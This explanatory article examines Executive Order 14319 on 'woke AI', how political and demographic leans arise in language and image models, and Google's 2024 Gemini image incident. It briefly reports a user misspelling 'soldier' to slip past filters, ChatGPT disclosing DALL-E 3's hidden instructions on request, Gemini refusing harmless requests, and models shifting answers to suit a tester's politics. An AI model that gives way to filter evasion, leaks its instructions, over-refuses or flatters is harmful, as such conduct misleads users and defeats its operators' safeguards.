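# Treating Diversity, Equity and Inclusion Content as Ideological Bias in AI Outputs

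## What the order says, and how a model's answers are shaped

*Executive Order 14319*, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025, limits which large language models United States federal agencies may buy. A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to write replies to whatever a user types. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all run on one. The order justifies its limits by claiming that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), once in a model, "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes". DEI is the common name for efforts to widen the representation and fair treatment of groups such as women and racial minorities.

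Officials in the Biden administration had mostly feared that AI would discriminate against minorities. In the months before the order, according to The New York Sun's *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention*, "woke AI" replaced algorithmic discrimination as the problem the White House and Republican Congress wanted to fix. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed fifteen technology companies over past efforts to "advance equity" in AI. The standards branch of the Commerce Department dropped AI fairness from its appeal to outside researchers and told them to work on "reducing ideological bias".

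### Four things under one name

The order counts four different kinds of things as DEI in a model. If a teacher asked a chatbot for a poster on why so few engineers are women, with a picture of an engineer and two sentences of explanation, all four could appear on the poster.

The definition begins with suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex. A tester can identify this kind of factual error by checking the reply against the record. For example, if the poster gives the wrong share of women among engineers, anyone can look up the correct figure.

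The order next lists the manipulation of "racial or sexual representation" in outputs. If a generator is asked for a picture of an engineer and shows a woman, that isn't an error, since some engineers are women. A pattern appears only over many pictures, and a tester must first decide whether to compare them with the actual workforce, the whole population, or the generator's training images. The word "manipulation" also implies that an unadjusted system would get the proportions right, which Google's explanation of its image tool's failure in February 2024 gives reason to doubt. *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025), an Associated Press report in The Star, recounts that Google said it had overcompensated for a technology that, left alone, tended to favor lighter-skinned people. Pictures of historical figures are easier to test because the historical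 record supplies the comparison.

The definition also covers the incorporation of concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Read literally, this part would count even an accurate explanation of systemic racism that a user asked for as DEI. It is easy to check whether the poster mentions unconscious bias but much harder to judge whether the mention distorts anything. The model could report that some researchers blame unconscious bias and others point to differences in interests, or it could present one explanation as settled. A fair test has to distinguish description from assertion and then look at the evidence for what the model asserted, and that evidence differs from concept to concept.

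The last part is discrimination by race or sex, meaning unequal treatment. To check for it, the teacher could ask for a second poster, on why so few nurses are men, and compare the two. Researchers call this a paired-prompt test, which asks the same question several times and changes only the group. A model that attributes both gaps to unconscious bias would pass because it treats the sexes alike, but it would fail another part because it incorporates a concept the order lists.

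### The incidents and the two principles

The Trump administration offers three incidents as proof. One major model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but granted the same request for other races. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order does not name the models, and the White House fact sheet published the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), leaves out the second incident.

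Two of the three incidents concern images, but the order's rules apply to language models, which it defines as models that generate "natural-language responses to user prompts". The order mentions other kinds of AI only to say that the government's budget office should advise agencies on them. The image incidents still have some relevance to language models, because a chatbot often passes a request for a picture to a separate image generator, and a language model may edit the request first. However, they are weak evidence of how language models write prose. The order gives a cause only for the incident involving the Vikings, saying that the model erred because it "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy".

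Agencies may buy only models built according to two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, to give priority to objectivity, scientific inquiry and accuracy about history, and to admit uncertainty when the reliable evidence has gaps or conflicts. The second, ideological neutrality, requires that models not manipulate responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" and that developers not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

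These halves set different standards, since one covers the model's responses and the other covers what its developers intended. Critics and defenders of the order have tended to focus on different halves. Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the text does not even prohibit an ideological agenda, so long as the developer discloses it. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ends. Chilson's reading fits the half about developers. The center's objection has more force against the half about responses, where disclosing an agenda does not excuse it.

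### Where the argument came from

Axios credits the order's design to David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser. Sacks told reporters that among ideological biases "really DEI is the main one". He turned to Christopher Rufo, a conservative writer known for campaigns against DEI programs in universities and workplaces, for the definition. Rufo wrote in City Journal that Sacks contacted him several weeks before the signing to ask how one might define "woke AI", and Sacks publicly credited him afterwards.

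Rufo argues that every AI company chooses the values in its models, whether or not it admits this, so the only question is which values. He cites the "constitution" that Anthropic published for its model Claude, which he reads as borrowing from critical race theory. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and adviser to Trump, went further, saying of Google's pictures, "It's 100% intentional." Scholars whom NPR interviewed for a story on Michigan Public (2025) disagreed. They saw no proof that the makers of any major chatbot had designed it to give liberal answers and censor conservative ones.

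Rufo is right that companies choose values, but a chosen value may have no effect on a given answer, or an effect the company never wanted. To connect a choice to an answer, one has to know where in the system the company made that choice.

### From training data to the finished reply

The teacher's poster passes through five places where a developer can affect it.

A developer builds a base model by training it to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. The model learns the associations in that text, including those between women, engineering and explanations for the field's gender gap. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the open training sets of three model families and used other language models to sort the documents by political leaning. Most were neutral. Among the rest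 of the text used for base models, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. Left-leaning texts were more often about minority rights, gender equality and the representation of women and people of color in the media, while right-leaning texts were more often about markets, taxation, Christianity and gun laws. A model trained on such a collection will therefore learn about women in engineering more often from left-leaning text. The two least curated collections had the highest ratios, so the imbalance is hard to attribute to the people who filter the data.

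The developer then fine-tunes the finished base model, training it further on example conversations and human ratings. People compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one, and the model learns to produce more replies like it. This stage sets the model's manner and what it refuses to do. In the teacher's case, it largely determines whether the two sentences list several explanations or push one. A company can also reward specific traits. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives several that the company has used in training since early 2024, including a commitment to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal.

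Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, before and after fine-tuning. The base model completed "DEI programs in the federal government are" with "not only a good idea, they are the law", while the fine-tuned version described what such programs set out to do. The base model also called Medicare for All a disaster for the American people, and fine-tuning muted that opinion too. In this model, fine-tuning made partisan opinions on both sides more neutral. Fine-tuning can also shift political answers when the training isn't about politics. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones. Both copies' political answers shifted substantially, mostly in similar ways and with no clear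 liberal or conservative direction.

When the teacher types the request, the model has already received a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the developer that users usually do not see. It might include a line about showing people of varied backgrounds, or one about staying out of political disputes. The developer can change it quickly, without retraining the model. It affects the model's answers, but not always as intended. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website. With the instructions, the model's score for using a similar tone toward matched left-wing and right-wing subjects rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its score for giving direct, useful answers fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The same model can therefore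 give different answers on a company's website and through its programming interface, where the instructions are absent.

A request for a picture goes through one more step. Before an image generator receives "an engineer", a language model may rewrite the request in more detail, such as "a Black woman in a hard hat inspecting a bridge". Developers do this because detailed requests produce better pictures, and the rewriting is also a convenient place to add diversity. The teacher sees the picture but not the new wording. Andreessen described an "override in the system" behind Google's pictures, which fits an instruction of this kind better than it fits training. The order attributes them to training. The difference affects the remedy, because a developer can delete an instruction in an afternoon but has to train a model further to change what it has learned.

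The last step is an output filter, a separate check that can block or replace the finished text or image. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher, 2026) places such filtering at the end of a long series of measures against bias that begins with the choice of data. If the poster arrives without its picture, the teacher cannot tell whether the model had learned to decline or a filter blocked the image afterwards.

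### Systematic is not the same as intended

People who argue about these cases tend to confuse whether a model has a systematic bias with whether anyone intended it. A systematic bias is a lean in one direction that recurs across many prompts, versions or developers.

Whether a bias is systematic and whether anyone intended it are separate questions. If a model leans left because the web does, the lean is systematic, but perhaps nobody wanted it. If one employee slips a slogan into a system prompt for a day, the result is intended but short-lived. Overcorrection falls between these. A developer adopts a measure to correct one fault, such as image generators that draw only white doctors, and the measure then applies where it does not fit, such as a request for medieval popes. The developer intended the measure but not that result. Andreessen's "100% intentional" could therefore be true of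 the instruction, and Google's talk of overcompensation true of the result.

Google's explanation that it overcorrected does not answer the charge of systematic bias, though. An overcorrection in a system prompt or a rewriting step affects every request that passes through it and pushes them all in the same direction. The explanation covers how the slant arose, but not how far it reached or how long it lasted.

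### What would count as evidence

The clearest sign of a systematic lean is that it recurs. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), a role-play test scored from -100 for the most conservative ideals to +100 for the most liberal, seven of eight models averaged between 19 and 39. The exception was Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, whose slightly conservative average did not differ reliably from zero. Phan and colleagues found a similar split among newer models by making them choose between pairs of policies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fell on the Democratic side of their scale and Grok 4.3 on the Republican side, though much closer to the middle than any of the leading Republicans in the comparison. A left lean in models from several companies is unlikely to be one engineer's doing, but it doesn't prove a shared agenda either, because the companies train their models on much of the same web text. Ceron and colleagues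 chose training sets with as little overlap as they could find, and the political stances in them still matched closely.

Such results depend heavily on how the tester asks. Many studies use forced-choice questions, which allow only answers such as "agree" or "disagree". Tam argues that this format may itself produce the left lean, since a model that would otherwise set out both sides has to pick one. The argument has some merit, but users who demand a yes or no also get a forced answer. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that all six models it tested moved right when told that the person asking was a conservative Republican, and that those that had leaned furthest left moved most. The political lean that a test records may therefore partly reflect what the model infers about the tester's politics.

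Paired-prompt tests avoid some of these problems because they compare a model with itself. Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides through six models and scored how evenly each model helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Llama 4 66%. Phan and colleagues later used the same public set of requests on newer models, and Grok 4.3 scored 53%. The two teams configured the models differently, which may explain part of Grok's drop, but the drop is still a good reason not to judge a developer by one version. These scores measure the size of a gap, not its direction. On Phan and colleagues' own consistency test, Grok 4.3 came last among the leading models, and it was the only one of them with right-leaning policy choices. To support the order's claim, a paired test has to show repeatedly which group or side the model favors.

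Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version helps locate the cause, but the studies conflict. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well ten models predicted the texts of political parties. The models predicted far-right and nationalist texts less well than social-democratic ones, and base and fine-tuned versions largely agreed, which points to the training data. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached the opposite conclusion about countries. Six of their seven base models were close to neutral in disputes between states, and after fine-tuning six of the seven had moved in the direction expected from the developer's home country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favor. Some of the conflict comes from the test methods. A base model has not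 been trained to answer questions, so a multiple-choice test may miss an existing preference, as Bladon and Bent concede.

On American left-right politics, a model's lean most likely comes from both pretraining and fine-tuning. In Olmo 3, the only model for which Ceron and colleagues had data from several stages, the base version already leaned the same way as later versions. The example conversations used for fine-tuning were even more lopsided, with about six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The data and the answers were strongly correlated, but nobody altered the data to test whether the answers would change. Even a lean that clearly arises in fine-tuning may not be deliberate, as Terry's sports fans show.

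The best evidence of intention is what developers write down, such as system prompts, guidelines for raters, lists of traits and internal messages. The order lets companies show their neutrality by disclosing such material, and *Prompt Governance?* (2026) finds that the budget office's guidance assumes reading a prompt is enough to judge it. That assumes too much, because a document can show that a company wanted diverse pictures or even-handed answers, but not how the instruction affected the model's output. Anthropic's own even-handedness prompt, for example, made Claude both more balanced and less useful. When the output matches what the document asked for, the company intended it. The case for overcorrection is strongest when the output clearly differs from the written aim, for instance when a company asked for variety among present-day doctors and got it among medieval popes.

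## Gemini's images of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings

The details of the first incident in the order match what happened with Google's chatbot Gemini in February 2024. Early that month, Google let Gemini generate images on request, including images of people. About three weeks later, the company stopped it from generating images of people.

### What users asked for and what they got

Most of the evidence consists of screenshots that users posted on the social network X. One account, @EndofWokeness, asked for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America". According to The Washington Post, the post showed four men in colonial-era clothes: a Native American man in a traditional headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with darker skin. The same account showed that the prompt "an image of a Viking" had produced a non-white man and a Black woman, and that "an image of a pope" had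 produced an Indian woman and a Black man.

Some of these pictures are more wrong than others. The Founding Fathers were a small group of known men, all of them white, so all four portraits are false. The female pope is also wrong, because the Catholic Church bars women from the office. The Black pope is a harder case because, as the Post pointed out, several cardinals then seen as contenders to succeed Pope Francis were Black men from African countries. Archaeologists have found evidence of Black people living in Viking-era Britain, so a Black Viking is unlikely but not impossible, and one such picture among many would hardly have caused a scandal. The problem was that the posted results for Vikings and popes included no white men.

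The most notorious pictures came from a request for a German soldier of 1943. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* explained that the user had misspelled "soldier" on purpose to get past filters that would have blocked Nazi images. Econlib's *An AI Bot Hallucinating about DEI* (2024) described the four results: a very young man, an Asian woman, a Black man, and a female medic, possibly from an ethnic minority, helping what looked like a wounded American. The misspelling explains why Gemini drew Nazi soldiers at all, but not their race or sex, which the user had not mentioned. The order does not mention this example.

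Gemini apparently produced inaccurate pictures even when asked for accuracy. Ars Technica illustrated an article on the inaccurate pictures with Gemini's results for a "historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 645* includes the article among 35 press reports and responses on Gemini's troubles.

Screenshots cannot show how often this happened, because people post the strangest results. Shortly before Google switched the feature off, a Washington Post reporter made six requests that did not mention race, including ones for an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple, and got white people. So Gemini could draw white people for at least some everyday requests, although it refused other requests that specifically asked for them.

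The complaints reached Google's leadership within days. AFP's *Google rows back AI-image tool after WWII gaffe* (2024) dated the soldier pictures to 20 February. Elon Musk, who owns X, and the psychologist Jordan Peterson spread the criticism. On Wednesday 21 February Google replied that showing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing", because people around the world use Gemini, but that it was "missing the mark here". On Thursday the New York Post put one of the images on its front page, and Google paused all images of people that morning. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* noted that House Republicans shared the front page with the caption "Joe Biden's America". Google published its explanation the next day.

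### How "a Founding Father" could become four men of different races

Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained what happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people, and had also wanted it to suit users everywhere. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity.

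Raghavan named two faults. Google had tuned the model to show "a range of people" but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, which explains the images of popes and Vikings. The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

This account gives the purpose of the tuning but not the machinery. For that, the fullest source is Mike Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, an article for the online publication Pirate Wires based on interviews with unnamed Google employees. They described a chain of models between the user and the picture. With a request for an auto mechanic, which is Solana's example, it worked like this:

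1. The user types "show me an auto mechanic", and Gemini recognizes a request for a picture.
2. Gemini passes the request to a smaller language model that exists only to rewrite prompts.
3. The smaller model turns the request into several more detailed ones. One asks for an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, another for an African American woman with a wrench, and another for a Native American mechanic in a hard hat.
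4. The image generator checks these new requests against Google's safety rules, which cover matters such as self-harm, children and real people. It then draws the pictures.
5. The system checks the finished pictures against the same rules and returns them to the user.

The smaller model had learned to rewrite prompts this way from examples written by a third Google language model, which had a "preamble" on diversity that ran to several pages. Engineers fine-tuned the smaller model on these examples using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Training a model to do one narrow task this way takes little computing power.

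The habit is fairly harmless in the mechanic example, because all three people could be mechanics and a user who dislikes the selection can ask for something else.

If a user types "a portrait of a Founding Father of America", a rewriting model that has learned from examples like the mechanic will keep the subject and vary the ethnicity. It might send on "a Native American Founding Father in colonial dress" and "a Black Founding Father in colonial dress". The image generator receives only the new wording and draws what it describes. Neither safety check stops the result, because the checks screen for things like self-harm and children rather than historical mistakes.

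Those two rewritten prompts are guesses, but the pictures fit them well. The men wore eighteenth-century clothes but differed in ethnicity. The headdress also fits, because image generators tend to draw the most familiar image associated with a word and might well add a headdress if their instructions included the words "Native American".

The example also shows why the fault would be easy to build in. A user who asks for "a Founding Father" implies a race without stating it, unlike one who asks for "a white veterinarian". In July 2022 OpenAI had made a similar change to DALL-E, its image generator, for requests that asked for a person without specifying race or gender. Requests for a pope, a Viking or a Founding Father all count as unspecified under that test. A rewriting model needs some knowledge of history, as well as a rule about the user's wording, to leave such requests unchanged.

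### What Google confirmed and what rests on unnamed employees

Google confirmed that it had deliberately tuned the feature to vary the people in its pictures and that the tuning had made historical ones inaccurate. Raghavan also confirmed that the feature ran on the image generator Imagen 2, and stressed that it was separate from Google's search engine and underlying AI models. His post does not mention rewriting. The descriptions of the small rewriting model, the long preamble and the training method all come from Solana's unnamed sources.

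In the week of the pause, the technology newsletter Platformer also blamed rewritten prompts. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, told the Post that Google might be adding ethnic terms to prompts out of users' sight. She was reasoning from the pictures, though, and offered a second possibility. Google might generate ten pictures for each request, measure the skin tone of the people in them, and rank those with darker skin first, so that the user would mostly see those pictures.

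Rewriting the prompt explains the Founding Fathers images better than sorting alone. Sorting can only promote pictures that the generator has already drawn, and ten attempts at an unmodified request for a Founding Father are unlikely to include a man in a Native American headdress. The pictures of popes and soldiers don't show which method was used, and Google declined to answer the Post's questions.

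### Testing the order's sentence

The order (Federal Register, 2025) first states that a major model "changed the race or sex of historical figures". The screenshots support this, and Google admitted that the model produced inaccurate historical images. The word "figures" is a little loose, because the posted requests were for types of people rather than named individuals such as George Washington. That matters little for the Founding Fathers and somewhat more for popes, because a picture of a pope could show a future one.

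The order says this happened because the model "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". If Solana's sources are right, "trained" is accurate, but it applies to the small model that rewrote the prompts. Neither Google nor Solana reported that Google had taught Gemini's main language model a false history of the United States. Gemini might well have named the Founding Fathers correctly in text while its image feature drew them incorrectly.

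The phrase "DEI requirements" is well supported. Google said openly that it tuned Gemini to show a range of people, which makes diversity a requirement in the ordinary sense. In Solana's account, one person close to the project estimated that the team spent about half its engineering hours on diversity. If that is accurate, diversity was a central part of the product.

"At the cost of accuracy" correctly describes what happened, but it is less clear that Google knowingly accepted the loss of accuracy. The strongest evidence that it did is Solana's report that colleagues had warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before launch, and that the team knew its diversity measures were worsening the results of even harmless requests. If the report is right, Google released the feature knowing about at least part of the problem, which would make the failure careless and arguably reckless.

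It would still not show that anyone at Google wanted to falsify history. Solana's example from the rewriting step is a present-day mechanic. Raghavan wrote that users who ask for people in a particular historical setting should "absolutely" get an accurate picture, and that Google had not wanted inaccurate historical images. He had an obvious interest in saying so afterwards, but the pictures embarrassed Google and led it to withdraw a feature it had just launched, and nobody has produced an instruction that asked for Black Founding Fathers. The AI Incident Database lists the intent as "unintentional", but a machine assigned that label, so it adds little.

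### Company culture or a brittle rule

On 27 February Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told employees that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias". NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* quoted the memo, in which he called this "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes, new product guidelines and better testing before launches. The word "bias" was franker than Raghavan's earlier description of overcompensation, but Pichai did not say where the bias had come from.

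By then the complaints also covered Gemini's written answers. When asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, Gemini had replied that it was difficult to say. It had also declined to help promote meat or write a brief about fossil fuels. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, changed his mind about Google because of such answers. When only the pictures were at issue, he had accused Google of timidity, saying it trained its models too aggressively because it feared bad press. He now argued that a merely timid company would not release a chatbot with such provocative opinions. Thompson concluded that Google's culture had led some employees to think they had a duty to tell users what to believe, and that the company should remove those employees and the managers who had indulged them, up to and including Pichai.

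Solana also blamed the culture, but his account fits less well with a deliberate plan. The employees in his article described a company where teams worked in isolation, most people were afraid to object, and nobody seemed to be in charge. None of them could name anyone responsible for the pictures. Solana is scathing about DEI throughout, but he called it a symptom of larger problems at Google. The employees were disgruntled and eager to talk, which is a reason to treat their judgments of colleagues with care. Their description of the software is more specific and fits what Google admitted.

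The usual reply is that Google's aim was reasonable but its rule was too rigid. One critic who had posted the images of German soldiers thought diversity was good in certain cases but that Gemini had applied it without nuance, according to a report by The Verge that downes.ca reproduced in part. A rule that varies the people shown when a user asks for mechanics also varies them when a user asks for popes, so it could produce the pope images without anyone at Google intending them.

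Nate Silver, a statistician and political writer, thought this was too lenient on Google. He argued that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed" and that a request for Vikings is an ordinary case that any tester would think to try. His objection is strong because a brittle rule explains the pictures but not why Google released the feature when a few minutes of testing would have exposed the fault. Google's culture may explain the release, particularly if employees had seen the problem and kept quiet or had warned the team without effect.

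Culture at Google cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Meta made the same mistake within weeks of Google. The AI Incident Database includes a Times of India report that Meta's image generator, Imagine, had also drawn people of color as Founding Fathers. Most likely, both companies had tried to stop their image generators from reproducing stereotypes but used measures too crude for historical subjects.

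That makes the pictures an overcorrection, and there are also signs of a systematic bias. Images of popes, Vikings, soldiers and Founding Fathers all leaned away from white men, and a second developer's product showed the same lean. The Post's reporter also received images of white engineers and teachers, which suggests that the lean was not constant. Measuring its strength would have required a count over many random requests, which the screenshots don't provide.

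### The inquiry in Congress

Republicans in Congress wanted to know who had made these decisions. In a letter published by her office, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, asked Google to explain "in simple terms" the decisions that had led to "diverse" Founding Fathers. She also asked whether the company would put factual accuracy ahead of ideological viewpoints when training future models. The order later required much the same of every company that sells language models to the government.

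The House Judiciary Committee, under its Republican chairman Jim Jordan, charged that the Biden administration's policy on equity led to Gemini's behavior. To prove this, the committee would need something like a message in which an official pressed Google to diversify its pictures, or a Google document that gave federal policy as the reason for doing so. The administration's support for equity isn't enough to prove the charge, because Google also had a commercial reason to add diversity, since it sells to users all over the world. According to the Post, developers typically adopt system-level rules of this kind in response to bad publicity.

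The committee's later publications contain little on the point. The House Judiciary Committee's list of reports, which runs to July 2026, has only one title about AI from after the Gemini affair, *The Federal Government's Attempt to Control Artificial Intelligence to Suppress Free Speech*, dated 18 December 2024, and that title concerns the government's conduct rather than Google's image feature. The committee was still gathering evidence three months later. Its list of letters shows that Jordan wrote to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and to other firms on 13 March 2025 about "Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure" on AI companies. Digital Policy Alert's *House Judiciary Committee announced investigation into Alphabet over government role* summarizes the letter as a request for documents going back to January 2020, to find out whether officials had colluded with AI developers to suppress lawful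 speech. Such a broad request, a year after the pictures, would be odd if the committee already had proof about Gemini.

Google did eventually admit to pressure from the Biden administration, but over YouTube rather than Gemini. In September 2025 it told the committee that officials had pressed it to remove videos, including some that broke none of the site's rules. The Washington Examiner's *Google extends olive branch to conservatives as it seeks federal contracts* (2025) reported the admission alongside the company's pursuit of government business. Jamie Raskin (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, compared the admission to a coerced confession. He wrote that none of the 20 Alphabet employees the committee had interviewed had testified to coercion or undue pressure from the Biden administration.

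Both the admission and Raskin's reply are about YouTube, mainly its rules on COVID-19. They are not evidence of how Google designed Gemini's image generation. Someone who believes the committee's charge could still argue that a government willing to pressure Google over videos might also have pressured it over AI, and that possibility is a reason to ask for the documents.

### How Google brought back images of people

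Pichai hoped to relaunch the feature within weeks, but Google took six months. In late August 2024 Google's *New in Gemini* announced that images of people would return with a new image generator, Imagen 3, starting with paying users who wrote in English. Google said it had made technical improvements and, according to CBS News' *Google relaunches Gemini AI tool that lets users create images of people*, improved how it evaluated the results.

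The long delay is easier to understand if the fault lay in a trained rewriting model, as Solana's sources described, rather than in a line of instructions. Google would have had to retrain or replace the model, because removing it would have brought back the stereotyped pictures the company had been trying to avoid. To protect its reputation, Google may also have waited longer than the repair required.

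Google also barred the new version from generating photorealistic images of identifiable individuals, images of children, and gory, violent or sexual scenes, according to Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again*. These limits would probably stop a realistic photograph of a particular pope. They don't apply to a request for "a pope" or "a Viking", which names nobody, so the result still depends on how well the system accounts for who popes and Vikings were historically.

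Google's announcement promised better pictures but gave no success rates for historical requests, and the company has since moved on to newer image generators. Finding out how the current generator handles a pope, a Viking or a Founding Father requires sending each request many times and counting the results. The pictures described in the order don't show how it performs, because they came from a version that Google switched off seventeen months before Trump signed the order.

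## Image generators with and without diversity instructions

Google tuned Gemini to vary the people in its pictures because image generators otherwise tend to draw the same kinds of people. Researchers test for this by giving a generator a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a surgeon", many times. They sort the people in the pictures by apparent race and sex and compare the totals with the makeup of the real profession. Other experiments test diversity instructions by adding one and then requesting pictures of historical subjects.

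### Who appears when nobody asks for variety

*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the open model Stable Diffusion depicted occupations according to old stereotypes rather than today's workforce. It used 100 pictures for each of ten prompts. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni and colleagues, 2023) used 30 pictures for each of 146 prompts and found that men and white people dominated them. These sample sizes come from a comparison of study designs in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026).

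*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) summarizes both findings, then tests whether later models have improved. Gupta and Brown sent 20 occupations, each in five neutral wordings, to four successive versions of Stable Diffusion and used software to label the person in each of the 8,000 pictures as a man or a woman. They ran the models on their own computer, so no company was adding instructions to the requests.

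Men appeared in 76.4% of the pictures, and in 57.6% even for jobs that women mostly do, such as nursing and social work. About 48% of American scientists are women, but the four versions drew women in only 1% to 18% of their pictures of scientists. Women make up 92% of American hair stylists but only 31% of those that one version, SDXL, drew. Averaged over all 20 jobs, the share of women in the versions' pictures was 20 to 31 percentage points below the real share. The gap was larger for SDXL than for the two versions before it, and smallest for the newest of the four. The labeling software makes mistakes, and only one person checked it, on 50 pictures, but it would have to mislabel women as men very often to produce gaps this large.

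Commercial generators lean the same way, though by very different amounts. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 generators on 75 occupations in the summer of 2025, using software from Contreras's own company. The share of men in the pictures ranged from 46.7% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73.3% for Recraft V3. Overall, the generators drew men in 93.0% of pictures of mostly male jobs, 68.3% for mixed jobs and 22.5% for mostly female jobs. Men's average shares of those jobs in the American workforce were 81.1%, 49.8% and 17.0%.

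Contreras's averages don't fully support his conclusion that the generators exaggerate stereotypes in both directions. For the mostly female jobs, the share of men was slightly higher in the pictures than in the workforce. A general tendency to draw men, on top of the usual stereotypes, fits the three pairs of numbers better. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) found a similar tendency in Midjourney, which drew men in 73.9% of 134 pictures for prompts that didn't mention sex. The share was 82.1% when the prompt named the job and 65.7% when it described the work instead.

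Image generators don't always underrepresent women. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared two commercial generators with Finnish job statistics. For jobs that Finnish men and women do in roughly equal numbers, Ideogram showed women in 48.4% of its pictures and DALL-E 3 in 3.2%.

Results for race vary more between generators. Mucher and colleagues asked three recent generators for pictures of a person with a certain job, from a certain place or with a certain surname. They made 100 pictures for each of 150 prompts and compared them with United States census data. Google's Imagen 4 Fast and the German generator Flux Schnell overrepresented white people. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo underrepresented them, and it showed a larger share of chief executives as Asian than the census records.

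All three generators produced too few images of Black people. Only 172 of about 15,000 pictures from Imagen 4 Fast showed people classed as Black, and their share was below the census figure for every prompt where that figure was above 5%. Google's Gemini had become notorious two years earlier for the opposite fault. The team used another AI model to classify race, and it was unreliable for Hispanic people, but that can't explain such a large shortage of Black people. The team also tested the fast, cheap versions of the generators, so the results may not hold for the better ones.

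Training images explain part of the lean, and safety measures can add to it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reported that models trained on filtered images sometimes drew more men and fewer women than models trained on the full collection. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that women appear disproportionately often in sexual images, so filtering out those images removes women from the training data. The original broad filters had overcorrected in a way that favored men, which is partly why OpenAI loosened them for DALL-E 3.

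### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's July 2022 change to DALL-E 2 applied to prompts such as "firefighter" that don't specify race or gender. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the aim was to reflect "the diversity of the world's population". In an internal test, users were twelve times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. This shows that the change was easy to notice, but not whether the new mix matched the world's population or any other.

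With DALL-E 3, released in October 2023, ChatGPT rewrote the prompts, and this step became easier to see. In an early trial, OpenAI found that the people pictured tended to be white, young and female, so it tuned the rewriting to describe more varied people. The female majority contrasts with the counts above, perhaps because trial users asked for whatever they liked rather than for pictures of surgeons and pilots.

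The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* published the instructions, which ChatGPT would reveal if a user asked. OpenAI had not confirmed the text, but it was identical across different accounts. One rule was to "Diversify depictions of ALL images with people" by naming each person's descent and gender. The choices were supposed to be "grounded in reality". For example, the people in a given occupation should not all be of the same gender or race. The model was not supposed to change the origins of fictional characters. The rules made no such exception for historical groups, though the model was also supposed to keep to the intent of the original request.

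Developers who built products on DALL-E 3 could see the rewriting too. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, one developer described finding the added ethnicities by accident and wished OpenAI had announced them.

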